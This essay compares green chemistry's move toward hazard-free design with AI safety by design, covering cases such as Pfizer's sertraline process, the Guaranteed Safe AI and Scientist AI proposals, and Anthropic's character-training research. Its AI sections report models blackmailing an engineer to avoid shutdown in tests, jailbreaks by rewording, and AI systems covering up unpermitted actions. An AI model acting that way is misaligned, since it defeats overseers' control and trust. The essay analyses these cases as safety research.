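# Can AI development be redirected toward safety by design? Lessons from green chemistry

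## What green chemistry tried to change, and what safety by design means in AI

Green chemistry is the practice of designing chemical products and manufacturing processes to use and produce fewer hazardous substances, or none. It took shape in the United States in the early 1990s, largely inside the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as an alternative to making dangerous substances and then containing them. Its founders wanted chemists to design for safety as well as cost and performance. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly build systems to be as capable as possible, then train and restrict them to reduce the harm they do. Chemists have spent more than three decades trying to change their own approach, and their record is evidence on whether people in a field that rewards what its products can do will also learn to make those products safe from the start.

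### Hazard, exposure and risk

Household bleach can burn skin and eyes. This capacity to do harm is its hazard, and it is the same whether the bottle is on a high shelf or open on the kitchen floor. The bottle's location changes exposure, the extent to which people or the environment come into contact with the substance. Risk, the likelihood that somebody gets hurt, depends on both hazard and exposure. The precautions in the Virginia Department of Health's *What is bleach?* mostly reduce exposure. Wearing gloves and eye protection, working in a well-ventilated space, and storing the bottle out of children's reach all limit contact without making the bleach less hazardous. Much regulation also relies on limiting exposure. According to *Pesticide Hazard vs. Risk*, a fact sheet from the US National Pesticide Information Center, the EPA may register a toxic pesticide if it expects normal use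 to involve too little exposure to cause harm.

Controlling exposure to a hazard, for example by wearing gloves to handle a harsh cleaner, works only as long as people keep doing it. Switching to a cleaner too mild to burn anyone reduces the hazard itself, so people no longer have to remember gloves to avoid burns.

Factory owners face the same choice. If a process gives off a toxic gas, the owner can put a filter on the chimney. The filter is an added safeguard, a protection placed around a finished product or process that leaves the hazard in place. The gas still forms, workers still have to manage it on its way to the filter, and the neighbours are safe only while the filter works. Alternatively, the owner can practise safety by design and look for a process that never makes the gas.

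Monsanto changed how it made an ingredient of its herbicide Roundup. The traditional method required ammonia, formaldehyde, hydrochloric acid and acutely toxic hydrogen cyanide. The reaction gave off heat, so operators had to keep it from running out of control, and it produced up to a pound of waste for every seven pounds of product. The new process starts from diethanolamine, a less toxic and less volatile raw material, and uses a copper catalyst to remove hydrogen from it. This reaction absorbs heat, so it cannot run out of control, and using no cyanide eliminates the risk of a cyanide leak. Monsanto won a 1996 award under EPA's *Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge* for the new process, which also has a higher yield and fewer steps, according to the award notice. EPA said it had not verified the claims in that year's award summaries, so the figures are best read as Monsanto's own.

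Chemists had known the underlying reaction since 1945, but it was not used commercially until Monsanto developed catalysts that made it profitable. The redesign did not change the herbicide itself or any hazards it has. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer, wrote in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, that a process is safer by design only with respect to particular hazards, and that a change that lowers one may raise another. Hendershot also described a harder limit, which is that sometimes the property that makes a material dangerous is the one people want, as with gasoline, which must burn to be useful as fuel.

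### From safer plants to green chemistry

Engineers trying to prevent explosions worked out much of this before chemists trying to prevent pollution did. In June 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England blew up, killing 28 people. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. As Trevor Kletz explained in *Inherently Safer Plants*, only a little of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass, so the plant had to recycle the rest repeatedly and held a large stock of hot liquid under pressure. Kletz, then a safety adviser at the British company ICI, contributed to a government inquiry into the disaster's wider lessons. According to Flavell-While's 2012 profile, *Trevor Kletz*, he argued that the best remedy was to make the reaction more efficient and so keep less of the liquid on site, whereas the usual remedy was to add protective equipment.

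Kletz put the principle into the title of a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and the approach became known as inherently safer design. Its main strategies are to use less of a hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, handle it under milder conditions, and remove needless complexity. Kletz recalled that most plant designers were confident they could control hazards and had given little thought to how much dangerous material they kept. Then in 1984 methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India and killed at least 2,000 people. The chemical was an intermediate that was convenient but not essential to store. Many companies drastically cut their stocks of such materials afterwards. The idea had already been in print for six years when the gas escaped, but Kletz doubted that the people responsible at Union Carbide had heard of it.

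Around 1991 Kletz observed that the same principles ought to apply to pollution and waste, but he knew of no systematic review of their use there. EPA was just starting to fund work of this kind. The United States was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on controlling pollution and still producing millions of tons of it. In *Pollution Prevention and Premanufacture Notifications*, a manual chapter for companies introducing new chemicals, EPA conceded that compliance costs were "becoming prohibitive" for industry and consumers. Teaching material from the University of Scranton's *Green Chemistry* describes relations with industry at the time as adversarial and mistrustful.

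The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 made it national policy in the United States to prevent pollution at its source. In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a grants programme for chemists to design syntheses that prevent pollution. In 1993, according to EPA's history of the programme, it added safer solvents and safer products and renamed the programme "Green Chemistry". The award scheme that later honoured Monsanto followed in 1995, and participation was voluntary throughout.

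The chemist Paul Anastas coined the term in 1991, according to the encyclopedia entry *Green Chemistry*. Anastas and John Warner then wrote *Green Chemistry: Theory and Practice* (1998), the source of the field's most widely used definition and of the twelve design principles that chemists still cite. According to lecture notes for Texas A&M University's *Introduction to Green Chemistry*, earlier practice limited risk by controlling exposure, whereas chemists should now reduce the hazard itself. EPA's *Basics of Green Chemistry* excludes most clean-up technology from the definition, but it includes a harmless material for capturing mercury from air if that material replaces a hazardous one, because then nobody has to manufacture the hazardous one.

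Companies had a financial reason to adopt green chemistry. In *Barriers to the Implementation of Green Chemistry in the United States*, Matus, Anastas and colleagues (2012) point out that most environmental, health and safety rules reduce exposure, and that firms therefore spend heavily on mandated controls. In 2005, chemical manufacturers spent more on pollution abatement than any other industrial sector. A substance with no hazard would, in principle, need no such rules, so green chemistry offered firms a way to avoid these costs.

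### What chemists were rewarded for

According to EPA's manual chapter, chemists developing commercial substances traditionally looked for compounds that did the intended job and that they could make in the highest yield (the share of the theoretically possible product that a reaction actually produces) at the lowest direct cost. They gave little or no thought to whether the compound was toxic, or whether another way of making it would avoid toxic ingredients.

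To find out why this persisted, Matus and colleagues interviewed ten experts in 2006 and tested the results at a workshop of about thirty people the following year. They reported that academic chemists' careers depend on publishing in peer-reviewed journals and being seen by their peers as serious researchers. Industrial chemists advance by solving particular problems quickly, effectively and cheaply. Organic chemists typically had no working knowledge of toxicology, and toxicologists had no training in making molecules, so even a willing chemist could not easily tell which of two synthetic routes would do less harm downstream. They also described green chemistry as "competence destroying" because it rewards skills that established chemists lack, which threatens people who built careers on the old ones.

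This account comes from the reformers themselves. The interviewees all worked in green chemistry, Anastas co-wrote the paper, and EPA was promoting its own programme. The claim about training is the firmest because anyone can check a syllabus, and it would matter even if chemists' motives were better than the reformers supposed. If journals, employers and teachers all focus on what a molecule can do and leave its dangers to somebody else, a field can be driven by capability even though everyone in it cares about harm.

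### How developers make a frontier AI model

In AI, capability means what a system can do, whether or not it does what people want. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them.

Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, they run this data through a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model's task at this stage may be to predict the next word in a text. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions slightly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces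 a "base model" with broad knowledge but little tuning towards being helpful or harmless.

Developers then train the base model further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones, often based on human judgements. Some of this is alignment training, meant to make the system act as its developers intend, for instance by refusing to help build a weapon. Developers also use this stage to make the model more capable, for instance by rewarding correct solutions in mathematics and programming. Finally, they build the model into a product and add safeguards by filtering its inputs and outputs and monitoring how people use it.

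An output filter works like a chimney filter. The model still produces the dangerous answer, but the filter stops it before it reaches the user. If a company publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

Safety by design could start much earlier, with the data. Developers can remove hazardous material, such as text about dangerous pathogens, before pretraining begins. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats and from becoming able to generate child sexual abuse material. Filtering is probably the closest thing in AI to Kletz's smaller tank. It suits hazards that come from an identifiable body of knowledge, but it does much less about a model that pursues aims its developers never intended. Hendershot's gasoline problem also returns for some skills, because the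 knowledge that lets a model repair software includes a good deal about how to attack it.

Developers could also change the training objective itself. Bengio and colleagues note that training objectives often capture only part of what developers want. For example, predicting the next word overlaps with giving accurate and helpful information but is a different goal. A system whose basic training aimed directly at the right goal would be safe by design in the fullest sense. Researchers do not yet know how to train such a system reliably.

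Alignment training is hard to classify. It changes the model itself, which is a reason to call it design, but much of it comes after the model has gained its capabilities, and it may suppress a behaviour while leaving the capacity for it intact. Safety training sometimes fails when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data or puts a harmful request into the past tense. If rewording is enough to bring the behaviour back, the training has worked more like a filter than like a change of process. Chemical engineers have had the same difficulty deciding whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safe or only well protected. Hendershot argued in CEP that the label does not matter if the design is appropriate. The label matters a little more for AI because people actively try to get round the protections, so a useful test is whether the model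 stays safe after they succeed.

### What AI laboratories are rewarded for

Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs will pass one billion dollars by 2027 if costs keep growing as they have since 2020. Companies have to earn that money back while competing with each other, and one that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Much of the harm falls on people who neither build nor use the system. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image, for example, neither the user nor the developer has to take the harm to the victim into account.

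Safety still has some commercial value. Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them, so developers have good reason to pay for the parts of alignment training that improve the product. Misuse and malfunctions can also erode trust and slow adoption. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Commercial incentives are weak at protecting people who are not customers, as they were in chemistry before regulators stepped in.

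EPA could offer chemical companies relief from expensive rules. In February 2026, most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn practices into legal requirements. An AI laboratory that designs out a hazard therefore avoids fewer costs than a chemical company did and has less to gain from the effort, which makes green chemistry's approach harder to transfer to AI.

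### Three meanings of "redirected"

People who want to redirect a field toward safety may have quite different goals. The most modest is more safety research, meaning more money, people and papers. This is also the easiest to count, but it may change very little outside the laboratory. Matus and colleagues found that greener reactions often stayed inside the firms that invented them as trade secrets, or were hard to find in the literature because they weren't labeled as greener. AI researchers could likewise publish excellent work on filtering training data while companies keep training on the data they have.

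Safer products are a more demanding outcome. Monsanto's process is one example, by the company's account, and an AI model that had never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous would be another. Such products show that a safer design can work and sell, but they can remain exceptions. About two decades after EPA's first grants, Matus and colleagues cited an estimate that green chemistry products made up about 1 percent of the chemical sector.

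The most ambitious outcome is a change in what the whole field builds by default, including practitioners with no special interest in safety. Engineers had accepted whatever quantity of hazardous material a design called for until Kletz, with this kind of change in mind, asked them to "make a low inventory one of our aims". The equivalent in AI would be developers routinely leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model unless they had a reason to include it.

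The default probably matters more in AI than it did for pollution. Emissions add up, so each cleaner factory helps roughly in proportion to its size. Some of the harms feared from AI could come from a single capable model, and other developers' good practices would not prevent them. But AI has far fewer developers to persuade, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Chemistry's reformers had to reach drug makers, paper mills, textile firms and sporting goods companies that had not realised they were large-scale chemical producers.

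## Writing design rules that practitioners can follow

Anyone who wants a field to design for safety has to tell its practitioners what to do differently. Anastas and Warner did this for chemists in 1998 with twelve principles. The table groups them by aim and keeps their original numbers.

| Aim | Principle | What a chemist does |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste | 1. Waste prevention | Avoids making waste instead of treating it afterwards |
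| | 2. Atom economy | Picks reactions that put most of the starting atoms into the product |
| | 8. Reduce derivatives | Avoids temporary changes to a molecule, which add steps and reagents |
| | 9. Catalysis | Uses a little catalyst instead of reagents that the reaction consumes |
| | 11. Real-time pollution prevention | Monitors a reaction as it runs and corrects it before pollutants form |
| Less toxic inputs and products | 3. Less hazardous synthesis | Chooses routes that use and generate less toxic substances |
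| | 4. Safer chemicals | Designs products that do their job with as little toxicity as possible |
| | 5. Safer solvents and auxiliaries | Leaves out solvents and other helper substances, or uses harmless ones |
| | 12. Accident prevention | Chooses substances less likely to explode, burn or escape |
| Less energy, fewer finite resources | 6. Energy efficiency | Runs reactions near room temperature and pressure |
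| | 7. Renewable feedstocks | Starts from plant material, for example, instead of petroleum |
| Safe breakdown | 10. Design for degradation | Designs products that break down into harmless substances after use |

Chemists can apply many of these principles at the bench with their ordinary training. They know how to count steps, weigh waste, try a catalyst, lower a temperature or change a solvent. Principles 3, 4 and 10 are harder because they depend on what a molecule does in a body or a river. Understanding that requires toxicology, which organic chemists typically don't know. Principle 4 is the hardest because it requires a chemist to predict the toxicity of a molecule nobody has made yet.

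The aims can also conflict. Many drug syntheses use palladium, a scarce metal, to join molecular fragments, and some chemists want to replace it with nickel, which is more abundant. Lipshutz and Handa, in *Modernizing the 12 principles of green chemistry* (2026), object that nickel is more toxic, often needs toxic additives, and still requires organic solvents that end up as waste. The twelve principles include no way to decide which consideration should take priority.

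### How Pfizer redesigned sertraline

Pfizer's process for making sertraline, the active ingredient in the antidepressant Zoloft, is a good example of what chemists can do at the bench. The company replaced its first commercial route around 2000, and *A New and Simplified Process* (Taber, Pfisterer and Colberg, 2004) gives the details.

Both routes start from a compound called a tetralone and have three stages. In the first, the tetralone reacts with monomethylamine to form an intermediate called an imine, plus water. The water tends to turn the imine back into tetralone, so Pfizer originally added titanium tetrachloride to remove the water. But titanium tetrachloride reacts so fiercely with water that it endangered workers, and it left a fine solid waste that took a long time to filter out.

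In the second stage, a catalyst adds hydrogen to the imine. The product comes in two shapes, cis and trans, and only the cis form is useful. The original catalyst, palladium on carbon, made a good deal of the trans form and also stripped chlorine atoms off some molecules. Pfizer had to remove these impurities by crystallising the product from large volumes of solvent.

The third stage separates the left-handed and right-handed versions of the cis molecules, because only one version is the drug. Mandelic acid forms a salt with that version, and the salt crystallises out.

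The new process works because the imine barely dissolves in ethanol. As the imine forms, it drops out of the liquid as a solid, which largely keeps it from turning back into tetralone. The reaction is therefore more than 95 percent complete without any additive to remove the water. Pfizer's chemists then add hydrogen without first isolating the imine. They tested a range of catalysts and conditions and found that palladium on calcium carbonate made far less of the trans form. Finally, they filter off the catalyst, distil away the leftover monomethylamine and add mandelic acid, all in ethanol.

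| | Original route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| How the water problem is solved | About 140 tonnes of titanium tetrachloride a year | The imine drops out of the ethanol |
| Number of solvents | Five | Two |
| Volume of solvent | 100 percent | 24 percent |
| Ratio of cis to trans | At most 6 to 1 | More than 20 to 1 |
| Yield of the hydrogen stage | 75–79 percent | More than 94 percent |
| Solid titanium waste | About 440 tonnes a year | None |

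Pfizer was making a little over 100 tonnes of sertraline a year, and the old route produced up to four kilograms of titanium waste per kilogram of drug. Pfizer also stopped using several solvents, including methylene chloride and hexane. EPA, which gave the new process a Green Chemistry Challenge award in 2002, reported that overall yield had doubled and that Pfizer needed 45 percent less tetralone, the starting material. These figures roughly agree, since making the same amount of drug from 45 percent less tetralone means the yield is about 1.8 times as high. Even so, only about 40 percent of the tetralone ends up as the desired salt. This method can't exceed 50 percent, because half the starting molecules have the wrong handedness. All of these numbers come from Pfizer.

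A chemist following the principles would have looked to improve the solvents, the titanium and the catalyst. Thinking to exploit the imine's poor solubility took knowledge of this particular reaction. The chemists didn't need much toxicology, because the dangers of titanium tetrachloride were well known. The new process was also cheaper, so Pfizer had little reason to resist it.

Pfizer's better factory process did not change the drug itself, so sertraline capsules are still very toxic to aquatic life. To follow principles 4 and 10 as well, Pfizer would have had to find a molecule that works in the brain and then breaks down harmlessly in a river, and to put it through clinical trials as a new drug.

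### Principles without thresholds

The principles of green chemistry set no numerical targets that a chemist could fail to meet. Pfizer cut its solvent use by 76 percent, but a cut of 5 percent would also have been consistent with the principles. Lipshutz and Handa add that the principles include no consequences for chemists who ignore them. They believe chemists have adopted the principles too slowly, partly because of the wording. Most of the principles are written as nouns, such as "Waste Prevention", and Lipshutz and Handa want to replace these with verbs that chemists will treat as orders.

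Their new list, published in January 2026, begins "DO NOT CREATE WASTE!" Safer and recyclable solvents move up to second place. The third principle combines catalysis with less hazardous synthesis and adds "telescoping", running several steps in a row without isolating the product of each, as Pfizer did. The fourth combines safer chemicals with accident prevention. Energy efficiency, degradation and pollution prevention stay, while the principle on renewable feedstocks broadens into a search for "gifts" from nature. Under four new principles, chemists should consider toxicology when they design a product, calculate at least one broad measure of how green their work is, look to nature for solutions, and evaluate a project's environmental effects before starting it.

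To make room, Lipshutz and Handa dropped two of the original principles. They removed atom economy because few chemists had managed to apply it and because other measures now show more reliably whether a process is green. They removed "reduce derivatives" because chemists already follow it. They suspect this is mainly because extra steps lower the yield. If they are right, chemists adopted this principle more fully than the others because it served a goal they already had.

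The calculation requirement is the most useful addition because other people can check a calculation, but it sets no level that a process has to reach. "Do not create waste" is worse in this respect than the original, because no real process can meet it and it doesn't help a chemist choose between two imperfect ones. Lipshutz and Handa raise the idea of an enforced directive against organic waste only as a question. The list also reflects their research. Lipshutz has spent years developing reactions that run in water, and the new principles strongly favour water over other solvents. The advice may still be right, but a chemist whose reaction works badly in water would probably have written a different list.

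A good design rule for AI developers, then, would use only knowledge they already have and produce results that someone else can check. Researchers have proposed several approaches that could supply such rules.

### Proving that a system stays within bounds

The most demanding proposal, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), is to prove that a system is safe before anyone uses it. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

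Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical reactor. The world model would describe how the temperature responds to each valve setting, with a margin for uncertainty. The specification might be that the temperature never passes 200 degrees. The proof would show that no setting available to the system would break this limit. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so people would not have to trust whoever or whatever found it.

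This is the strictest of the AI proposals, and it has the threshold that the green chemistry principles lack. But the proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model assumes that valves never stick and one does, the reactor can overheat despite the proof. The difficulty is far greater for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody knows how to describe mathematically what would count as harm or what millions of people might do with its answers.

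The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks posed by other AI agents. One strand of the programme was to develop the machine learning needed for the gatekeeper, with a budget of £18 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

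ARIA cancelled that strand later in 2025, shortly before applications closed for its second phase. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders said a dedicated team now seemed much less worthwhile, because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. They based this on the trend across the last four or five frontier models. Nora Ammann has since become director, and the programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, with cybersecurity as a priority. Work on the mathematical languages for world models and proofs continues.

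The forecast about capabilities looks sound. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, for example, includes research on how language models are making it feasible to verify software on a much larger scale. But the new aim differs from the old one. Software proved free of certain flaws gives attackers, whether people or AI systems, less to exploit. This makes society less vulnerable to a dangerous model but does not make the model itself safer.

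### Building an AI that does not act

Another approach is to leave out the part of the system that pursues goals. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and other researchers proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have a world model that generates possible explanations for what it observes, and a second component that uses those explanations to answer questions with probabilities. For example, if asked whether a drug will damage the liver, Scientist AI would estimate how likely that is, taking into account every explanation that fits the evidence.

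Bengio and his colleagues worry that training a language model to imitate people and win their approval teaches it to flatter, deceive or protect itself. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming it is true. The researchers want a system with no goals of its own and no preference about what its answers lead to.

This resembles Monsanto's decision to stop using cyanide. A system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off. But people can add goals back. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. A simple program that automated this loop would turn the question-answering system into an agent. The researchers recognise this danger, and the design would still need controls on how people use it.

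They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail around ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate would give developers a number to work with, but the guardrail would only be an added safeguard, because the underlying agent would be as hazardous as before.

The 2025 paper was a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that June to pursue it. The large AI companies are instead building systems that carry out tasks, which their customers increasingly want. A system designed only to answer questions gives up much of that commercial value for safety, a large sacrifice unlike anything Pfizer's chemists faced.

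### Teaching a model the reasons

The third approach keeps the agent and tries to give it a better character. It is the closest to being ready to use because it fits how developers already train models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that leading models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios. In one, a model that learned it was about to be shut down often blackmailed the engineer responsible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried several remedies, mostly on the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

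They concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of conversations, but in the test the model used tools and acted on its own. They think the model fell back in this unfamiliar situation on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about treacherous machines. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

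Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only to 15 percent, from 22 percent. The researchers then produced new examples in which the AI acted in the same way but also reasoned about its ethics and values. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1 percent.

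A different set of examples worked equally well with only 3 million tokens. In these, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave advice. To make each example, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

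They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AI systems behave admirably. This training reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support a fairly practical rule, which is to train a model on the reasons for good behaviour, in varied settings, as well as on the behaviour itself. The best evidence is the comparison between 15 percent and 3 percent, because the AI in the examples did the right thing in both cases and the main difference was the reasoning. Developers can follow the rule without a theory of ethics or a new kind of AI. Following it also costs little and improves the product, so companies have the same sort of incentive that chemists had to avoid unnecessary steps.

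But the model keeps its capabilities. It still knows how to blackmail somebody, though it is much less inclined to. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have removed the danger. Their tests cover a limited number of scenarios, they do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. They also found that a model can give different answers when asked what it believes and what Claude believes, a sign that it had not fully taken on the character they tried to teach.

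Seven months later, another researcher at the same company was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), who heads a group that studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

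Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on test-like scenarios improved the test results without improving behaviour on separate audits. Training with reasons and stories worked better, but they tried it on older models and in a few kinds of situation. Anthropic has applied these methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5, so the later incidents happened despite them, although nobody can say how many more there would have been otherwise. For now, it is safest to assume that this training makes bad behaviour rarer, but by an amount that developers cannot predict for situations they have not tested.

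### Can a model be safe in itself?

Some safety engineers would object that all three approaches concentrate on the model. Dobbe (2022) makes this case in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft. In Leveson's view, safety depends on how all the parts of a system work together, including the people who operate it and the organisations that oversee them. A system can cause an accident even when every part works as intended. It follows that no model is safe or unsafe until somebody uses it.

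Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will occur. Even if its developers remove every measurable bias from the model, police officers who use it in a biased way will still make too many arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and the arrest records will bias the next version. Dutch tax and benefits authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud under a policy that included a risk-scoring system. With a more accurate model, the authorities might have accused fewer families, but the families also needed a fair way to contest the decision.

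The objection is right about harms like these, which come largely from how institutions use a model, and it also applies to obedience. A model that does what it is told is helpful to an honest user but dangerous when a criminal uses it, and making it more obedient won't change that.

It is less convincing as an argument against safety by design. If a plant has no cyanide, cyanide cannot leak from it, however careless the managers are. This claim covers only one hazard, as Hendershot said such claims should. Pfizer's new process still uses ethanol, which burns, and pressurized hydrogen, so the plant still needs precautions against fire, but it no longer needs them against titanium tetrachloride. Similarly, a developer can say that a model lacks a particular piece of dangerous knowledge without claiming that it is safe in every respect.

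Leveson's approach encourages engineers to design hazards out where they can. She defines a hazard as a state that the system should never be in. Dobbe notes that this definition gives designers more freedom to remove hazards, and that they can build the necessary limits into the technology as well as into the rules for using it. Dobbe rejects relying on the model alone. Models will sometimes fail, so the system around them needs a way to fail safely. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree, recommending close monitoring during training alongside their own methods.

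A design rule for AI should therefore name the hazard it removes and the system it applies to. A model that never learned about dangerous pathogens cannot explain them from memory, but it may find the same information in seconds if its developer connects it to a search engine. The model would satisfy a rule about training data, but a rule about the finished product would require the developer to test the model with the search engine attached.

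## Measuring safety without rewarding the wrong thing

Lipshutz and Handa want chemists to calculate at least one broad measure of how green their work is. A number makes a design rule easier to check. But once managers, customers or funders reward the number, people look for the easiest way to improve it, which may leave the hazard unchanged. Chemists have been choosing, misusing and correcting such measures since the early 1990s, and AI researchers now face many of the same problems.

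### Counting atoms and counting kilograms

Atom economy is the share of the mass of the reactants that ends up in the product. A chemist can work it out from the reaction equation alone, before doing any experiment:

Atom economy = molecular weight of the product ÷ total molecular weight of the reactants

This is the best the reaction could do if every molecule reacted as intended. Real reactions stop early or make unwanted by-products, and they usually take place in a solvent, which does not appear in the equation. Two other measures use weights from the actual process:

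E factor = kilograms of waste ÷ kilograms of product

Process mass intensity (PMI) = kilograms of all materials put in ÷ kilograms of product

These two carry the same information. Everything that goes into a process comes out as either product or waste, so the materials put in weigh as much as the product and the waste together. Dividing by the weight of the product gives:

PMI = E factor + 1

A process that uses 100 kilograms of materials to make one kilogram of a drug therefore has a PMI of 100 and an E factor of 99. The equation holds only if both measures count the same materials, and often they do not. Chemists have traditionally left water out of the E factor, but the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, a group of drug companies working with the American Chemical Society, counts it in PMI (*Convergent PMI Calculator*, 2014). In the group's 2008 benchmark of drug manufacturing, solvents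 made up 58 percent of the input mass, water 28 percent, reactants 8 percent and other materials 6 percent. If the 100 kilograms in the example had this make-up, leaving out the water would lower the E factor from 99 to 71 without any change to the process.

### What atom economy misses in ibuprofen

The painkiller ibuprofen is a standard classroom example of atom economy. The British company Boots first made it in six steps. Boots and Hoechst Celanese later developed a three-step route, known as BHC. The table lists the molecular weight of every reactant in each route's equations.

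| Reactant | Boots route | BHC route |
|---|---|---|
| Isobutylbenzene | 134 | 134 |
| Acetic anhydride | 102 | 102 |
| Ethyl chloroacetate | 122.5 | – |
| Sodium ethoxide | 68 | – |
| Hydroxylamine | 33 | – |
| Water and acid | 55 | – |
| Hydrogen | – | 2 |
| Carbon monoxide | – | 28 |
| Total | 514.5 | 266 |
| Ibuprofen | 206 | 206 |
| Atom economy | 40 percent | 77 percent |

The Boots route turns three-fifths of its reactants into something other than ibuprofen, and the BHC route turns less than a quarter. The BHC route's only by-product is acetic acid, which has other uses. If the company counts the acetic acid as a second product, atom economy rises from 77 to 100 percent, again without any change in the factory.

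The BHC route also needs hydrogen fluoride, which serves as both catalyst and solvent in the first step. Hydrogen fluoride is highly toxic and corrosive, and a burn from it can kill. None of it ends up in the ibuprofen and the plant recovers it for reuse, so it does not appear in the equation. The atom economy is 77 percent whether the plant holds a kilogram of hydrogen fluoride or a hundred tonnes, though Kletz would have asked about that quantity first. Hydrogen fluoride also adds little to the E factor and PMI if the company counts only what it buys to replace losses.

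Atom economy also leaves out a point in the BHC route's favour. The older route used a large amount of aluminium chloride to drive its first step, and this became waste that the calculation doesn't count. The BHC route is probably better overall, but a chemist could not establish that from atom economies of 40 and 77 percent.

The measure also covers only a small part of what a drug factory uses. Reactants make up 8 percent of the mass put in, so halving them would reduce the total by only 4 percent, which is less than cutting solvent use by a tenth would save.

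### How a process can look greener than it is

The Roundtable counts materials from the point where a synthesis starts with "commonly available materials", which gives companies some choice over where counting begins. A company that buys a nearly finished molecule and carries out the last two steps will have a much lower PMI than one that starts from simple chemicals, even if making the drug produces the same total waste.

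Roschangar, Colberg and colleagues (2016), in *A deeper shade of green*, measured how much such choices matter. They collected data on 46 manufacturing processes from nine large drug companies. Whenever a starting material cost more than $100 per mole (a standard count of molecules), they used published recipes to trace it back to cheaper materials and add the waste from making it. Without this rule, they would have missed an average of 20 percent of the waste.

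The choice of what to count made a much bigger difference. For drugs already on the market, the average E factor was 15 without solvents and water and 156 with them. A company could report its E factor either way, and leaving out solvents and water could make the result look about ten times as good.

Suppliers produced 44 percent of the waste from these marketed drugs, and 61 percent for drugs in late development. A company that reported only on its own plants would leave this waste out, and it could improve its figures by outsourcing more of the work. Roschangar and colleagues did not accuse any company of doing this, but their data show how much it could change the figures, so an outsider has reason to ask where in the production process the counting began.

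Even when reported honestly and completely, PMI treats a kilogram of water and a kilogram of hydrogen fluoride as equal. Chemists can lower it most by using less solvent and water, but they could also lower it by replacing a large amount of something mild with a small amount of something poisonous. This kind of regrettable substitution would count as progress. Comparing industries by mass is no better. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Nowak, Woźniakiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives typical E factors of around 0.1 for oil refining and 25 to 100 for pharmaceuticals, which would make oil refining one of the greenest branches of chemistry.

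The same researchers point out that chemists can choose among many greenness scores and tend to pick the quick, simple ones, and that companies misuse words like "green" and "eco" to sell things. With enough scores available, most processes will do well on at least one.

### Repairing the green measures

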